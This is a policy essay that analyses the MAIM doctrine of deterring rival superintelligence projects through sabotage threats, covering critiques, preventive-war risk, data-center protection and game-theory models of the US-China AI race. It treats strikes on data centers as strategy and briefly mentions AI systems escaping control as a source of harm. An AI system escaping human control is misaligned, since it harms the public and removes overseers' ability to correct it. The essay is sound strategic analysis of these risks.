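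Leaders who did see the danger might still be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. This is a serious problem for Hendrycks and Khoja because they use the same kind of American threat as their example of ambiguity that deters successfully. If the threat keeps China from attacking the US power grid, it may also deter sabotage of the power plants that supply an American recursion.

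On foresight, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. They say that many American national security analysts already understand the stakes, and that one should assume Chinese analysts do too. They also expect norms to change, as norms did with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms have already shifted somewhat. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it did so during a conflict with the United States and not to stop an AI project.

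Preparing an attack is much easier than ordering one, as American policy towards China's nuclear programme shows. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the episode only briefly, but it is a close precedent. The Kennedy administration feared a Chinese bomb and studied ways to prevent it, including air strikes. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about cooperating against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested its first bomb a month later.

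The United States had foresight and overwhelming nuclear superiority, and it still let China finish building a bomb. A defender of MAIM could say that Washington knew it could tolerate a small Chinese arsenal, whereas no government could tolerate a rival's superintelligence. But leaders would still have to be convinced of that difference before the superintelligence exists, which is the original difficulty.

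China might also see an American lead as an opportunity. Mueller suggests that Beijing could be content for the United States to reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Sabotaging the American project would then destroy the technology China hoped to steal. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley.

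Chinese officials have criticised American AI policy in more general terms. In August 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, opposed "camp-based confrontation" on AI when asked about American pressure on countries to choose between international partnerships, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). The following month the ministry rejected a call from Anthropic's chief executive for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, as ABC News reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An American official could not tell from such complaints whether China would attack a data center.

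Stokes has been much blunter, calling for the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to consider options that include preventive strikes on Chinese data centers. This is a think tank's proposal, not American policy, but the Chinese outlet Kankan News (看看新闻) reported his remarks in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), under a headline that attributed such talk to American desperation. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI, which may give the two governments a better way to explain themselves.

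Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and then 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give the whole sequence a probability of about 25 per cent. The figures are guesses, but even if China expected such a loss, Delaney thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it would not delay American AI by even six months.

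### What the threat has to outweigh

A credible threat can still be too weak to deter a state. Suppose, as a simplification, that a state gets nothing if it holds back, gains V if it wins the race, and loses C if its rivals sabotage the project. If p is the chance of successful sabotage, the average payoff from racing is (1 − p)V − pC. A state that goes by the average will hold back only if this is negative, which means p must exceed V/(V + C).

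If V is 100 and C is 10, the chance of successful sabotage must exceed 100/110, or about 91 per cent, to deter the state. If rivals also threatened to attack targets unrelated to AI as punishment, C might rise to 100, and the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. Abecassis expects that MAIM would need this kind of punishment, and considers it far more dangerous than a threat confined to the project.

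Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out, in a RAND paper that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its project loses it, just as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Sabotage therefore leaves the state no worse off than halting would, so C is zero and the threshold rises to 100 per cent, meaning that sabotage deters only if it is certain.

This goes too far if the state can stop short of a recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry, as MAIM permits, because it would then have data centers and commercial models to lose, and C would be greater than zero. But the formula also assumes that a state cannot win after successful sabotage. If the state in the first example still had a 30 per cent chance of winning after an attack, it would gain 30 on average and lose 10, so even sabotage that was sure to succeed would not deter it.

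Leaders may not decide by expected gain alone. Abecassis notes that a cautious government might give up the race if it thought it was very likely to lose a huge investment, even if the expected gain was positive. Fear could also push a government to keep racing, because if it expects its rival to win, it will see holding back as a loss.

The size of V is also disputed. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed state. If leaders believed him, V would be smaller and the race easier to deter, but their rivals would also have less reason to risk a war to stop it.

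### Moving the red line back

Abecassis proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Outsiders can monitor factories and data centers more easily than research, and an earlier line would give them longer to respond. They could also deny a rival the chips instead of trying to disable a nearly finished project. This would aim to prevent advanced AI development altogether, and Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines and say their proposed transparency measures could help states enforce them.

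Violations of an earlier red line would be easier to detect, but the line would be harder to defend with threats. A government might risk war to stop a superintelligence, but bombing a data center that could just as well be running chatbots would be much harder to justify. Companies have also built many large data centers, so a strict limit on computing power would require states to give up something they already have. Strategists call the use of threats to force such a change compellence, and generally consider it more difficult than deterrence because the target has to back down in public.

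## Whether sabotage threats would make the race stable, and what else might

A threat strong enough to stop a rival's project could still cause a war if it left both governments ready to attack on a bad report. For this reason, several RAND researchers doubt that MAIM would provide crisis stability.

### Striking first instead of striking back

In TIME, Hendrycks and his co-authors offered "the stability of MAD" as a model for AI. Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, in which neither superpower could profit from a first strike. Both sides tried to escape this position, but Mazarr thinks their leaders always knew that a large nuclear attack would be futile. Under MAIM, a well-timed first strike works, and each government must stay ready to launch one.

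Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and base their argument on features specific to AI. They add that MAD has lasted even though events have strained its assumptions. They also argue that because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, the victim doesn't have to know who sabotaged it. A state that expects someone to sabotage its project already has a reason to hold back.

This answers the complaint that MAIM is a poor copy of MAD, but it means the long nuclear peace can't be used as evidence that MAIM would be stable. The point about attribution is also hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to convey growing alarm, but a saboteur who stays hidden can't send that warning, because the target government wouldn't know who caused a training run to fail, or whether anybody did.

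The comparison with Iran that MAIM's proponents prefer is no more reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them. Even if MAIM doesn't need retaliation to work, the victim may retaliate anyway, and the attacker has to guess how far the victim will go.

Mazarr also argues that the leader has a reason to speed up, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals sabotage it can then prevent them from doing so. The threat of sabotage is therefore weakest against a government that thinks it is close to superintelligence. Its rivals can work this out too, which gives them a reason to attack sooner and on weaker evidence.

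### How many alarms would be real

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had made a related objection in their March 2025 RAND paper. They argued that because nobody will know exactly when a rival's project becomes dangerous, each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in his later essay.

An invented example shows how bad this could be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rival projects are real bids for dominance, and spies flag 80 per cent of the real bids and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the harmless projects. They would raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of the alarms would be real, and they would miss ten real bids. The same odds would apply to a single alarm, though no country will ever face 1,000 such projects.

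Suppose evidence of a rival's bid is wrong seven times out of ten, but an attack would certainly stop a real bid. Attacking then makes sense, on average, whenever the rival's success would be more than about 3.4 times as bad for the government as the attack. A government that fears subjection or extinction should therefore attack even when the alarm is probably false.

The escalation ladder makes such mistakes less harmful, because a government can answer a doubtful alarm with a minor cyberattack instead of missiles. But it doesn't make the alarms more accurate, and a government needs less evidence to launch a minor cyberattack than a missile strike. The result might be fewer disasters but much more sabotage.

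Inspections would help more. Suppose inspectors checked every flagged project and made errors at the same rates as the spies, but independently of them. They would confirm 32 of the 40 real bids and wrongly confirm about 10 of the 95 harmless projects, which would raise the share of alarms that were real from 30 to about 77 per cent. However, 18 of the 50 real bids would now escape detection. The inspectors' errors might also not be independent, since a government that had deceived the spies would presumably try to deceive the inspectors too.

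Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger, like poor visibility, to the race rather than to MAIM. They think it is greatest from countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, which might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. If they are right, escalation ladders and inspections would improve a situation that the race would create even without MAIM.

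The strength of this reply depends on what governments would believe if nobody had proposed MAIM. In early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that either side feared a sudden defeat. American officials assumed that they were ahead and would stay ahead, and most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he was right, a public doctrine of sabotage would spread the fear it is meant to manage. Jacob Stokes's later call for the US government to consider strikes on Chinese data centers suggests that people in Washington, at least in think tanks, were beginning to feel that fear by the summer.

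### When leaders choose preventive war

Burdette and Demelash studied this fear in another RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025). According to an extract in the newsletter Import AI, they concluded that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the risk rises further if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for whoever builds it first.

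These are nearly the same beliefs that Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to take seriously. Someone has to tell officials about them if they are true, preferably while also explaining escalation ladders and inspections, but spreading them if they are false or exaggerated makes war more likely without any benefit. Leaders who shared Fearon's doubts about AGI's coercive power, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, might be less afraid, but Rendall and colleagues' warning about groundless fears would still apply to everyone else.

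RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak list preventive war as one of six ways AI could lead to the next big war, but they think AI probably won't cause one.

Games give a rough idea of how people behave when they hold the dangerous beliefs. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes the Two Moonshots exercise, in which players advising an American president learned that China had launched a 200-billion-dollar programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Over six runs, players who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) covered an AI-race game in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader. The game's developers said this worried them more over time.

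These results are consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that belief is important, but they can't show how often real leaders would attack, because players don't face the consequences of ordering an air strike. RAND has since built Breakwater, a game specifically about instability in the US-China AI rivalry, and published its first observations from the game in 2026.

### Whether to protect the data centers

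Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, starts with formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr doesn't think either country would simply trust the other's word, but he sees the pledges as a basis for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to design pathogens. Each country would also gather as much intelligence as it could on the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

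Resilience is the most important part of Mazarr's proposal. He wants the United States to disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, actively defend them, and harden likely targets. He also wants society as a whole to have better cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure, and practice at working through disruption. He expects most of the danger to come from a long series of smaller harms caused by malicious groups or by AI systems that escape control. Missiles aimed at Chinese data centers would not prevent those harms.

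Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against whatever new military capabilities AI gives its adversaries. The goal is to avoid disaster during the transition to AGI, however it unfolds, and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

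Both proposals conflict directly with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues model their agreement against fortifying AI projects on the ABM Treaty, while Mazarr's precedent is the secure second strike. Both precedents are real, because Cold War stability depended on protecting weapons while leaving cities exposed. The disagreement is about whether data centers should be protected like missiles or left exposed like cities.

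A data center resembles both a city and a missile. It is a valuable possession that a state hates to put at risk, as a city is, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep it exposed for that reason. It can also contribute to a state's power to fight back, as a missile does, so losing it might leave the state helpless. But protecting a missile only guarantees that its owner can retaliate. If a protected data center could produce a superintelligence that cancelled everyone else's deterrent, it would be more like a missile shield, and the ABM Treaty would be the better guide. If it produced only useful weapons and faster research, protecting it would threaten nobody's survival, and Mazarr would have the better precedent.

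The two policies would also work badly together. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that fortifies its projects while refusing demands for transparency will have given "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Under Resilient Equilibrium, fortifying them would be ordinary prudence. If the United States adopted Mazarr's strategy while China accepted the reasoning behind MAIM, fortifications that the United States built for reassurance could look to China like the start of a bid for dominance. They would take years to build, and China would know during that time that it was losing its chance to attack.

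Mazarr wants each side to know as much as possible about the other's AI, but he also wants the United States to conceal parts of its own. If China did the same, each would know less about the other's AI, and false alarms would become more common. Hardening and spare capacity don't have this drawback because neither requires secrecy.

A ban on protection would be hard to maintain because states have other reasons to protect data centers. After Iran bombed Amazon data centers in March 2026, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to spread data centers out geographically and stop treating their defense as a matter of cybersecurity alone. Hendrycks himself wants AI companies to keep out terrorists. An agreement would have to permit enough protection to stop a regional enemy's drone but not enough to stop an attack by a superpower, which might also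 begin with a drone.

### Whether AI power arrives suddenly

The choice between these strategies depends heavily on how quickly AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, and thinks that many discoveries will take years to turn into usable goods or weapons. If he is right, there would be no single moment when anyone could gain hegemony. Delaney similarly argues, in a piece published by IAPS, that the size of the gap between two countries matters more than which one crosses some threshold a week earlier.

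Wildeford and Delaney argued that the United States and China were probably only months apart, too close for either to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could widen the gap quickly. If it made research ten times faster, a rival that started its own recursion three months later would begin 30 months behind, measured in ordinary progress. That is within the lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought might be decisive. So even gradual progress, made in many small steps, could be too fast for a rival to catch up.

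If superintelligence followed within days of a recursion, MAIM would fail because nobody could respond in time, and resilience would offer little protection against a state that could invent ways around every defence. MAIM would work best if the transition took several months, because rivals could see the danger and still have time to act. Fortified projects would also be most dangerous in that case. If the transition took many years, MAIM would have little use because no single advance would justify a war, but resilience would have time to work.

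Much of the resilience agenda would be worth having however fast AI advances. Better cybersecurity and disaster recovery protect a country from criminals and accidents whether or not anyone reaches superintelligence. But hardening the largest data centers becomes dangerous if Mazarr is wrong about the pace of AI progress.

He concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality, but he trusts leaders to notice that progress is gradual and to stay calm. That was easier to believe in early 2026 than it is now that the AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027. Even a government that only partly accepts that forecast might wonder whether it is safe to wait for proof.

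### What the game-theory models add

Formal models make it easier to see which beliefs lead to restraint, though they can't settle how fast AI will develop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Their economies grow most if both cooperate. In a single round, however, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

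Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the loss of control. In his first result, states sabotage one another in equilibrium, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states will want to do so but not the hope that they will only threaten to.

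*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the earlier choice of whether to speed up AGI development by spending less on safety. In the model, exactly one of two countries builds AGI and gets a payoff A, while the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still has a chance x, less than half, of building it. If both accelerate or neither does, their chances are equal. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for catastrophes such as a war or losing control of the AI.

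Against a cautious rival, acceleration therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, which makes the gain 24. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a small shared loss and a large one.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | If the rival is cautious | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stay cautious | 60 | 26 |
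| 10 | Accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| 40 | Stay cautious | 60 | −4 |
| 40 | Accelerate | 44 | 20 |

When the shared harm is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each instead of 60. When the harm is 40, a country does best by staying cautious as long as its rival does too. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it will accelerate as well, since it will suffer the shared harm either way. So agreeing about the danger is not enough to keep both countries cautious, and each also needs good evidence that the other is holding back.

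Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this last result assumes one country's acceleration alone creates the full risk of catastrophe. If a second racer made catastrophe much more likely, a country might stay cautious even after its rival had accelerated.

Abraham and colleagues leave sabotage out, but their model can be used to explore what it might do. If the threat of sabotage slowed whichever country accelerated, so that the cautious one's chance of being first rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the gain from accelerating would fall from 24 to 8. Mutual caution would then be stable even with a shared cost of only 10. This is probably the best formal case for MAIM, because it doesn't require anyone to become more worried about AI. However, it leaves out the harm that sabotage would do, and it requires rivals to know who is accelerating.

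In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly, AGI might arrive in any round, and both earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose each country keeps to a fixed policy, the numbers above still apply, and the shared cost is 10. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable as long as it earns each country at least 0.7 more per round than breaking away would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 14. Where the prize outweighs the danger, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

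Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model restraint is rational only if the shared danger exceeds the gain from racing and each state expects the other to hold back. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), preferring cooperation and carefully designed deterrence. Their position is compatible with MAIM's aims but doesn't commit them to its threat of sabotage.

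Governments would still have to agree on terms. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual one. An agreement to leave data centers exposed would face the same obstacle if China thought it would preserve an American lead. The two governments have at least begun to discuss AI at the highest level. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it was one of the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026.
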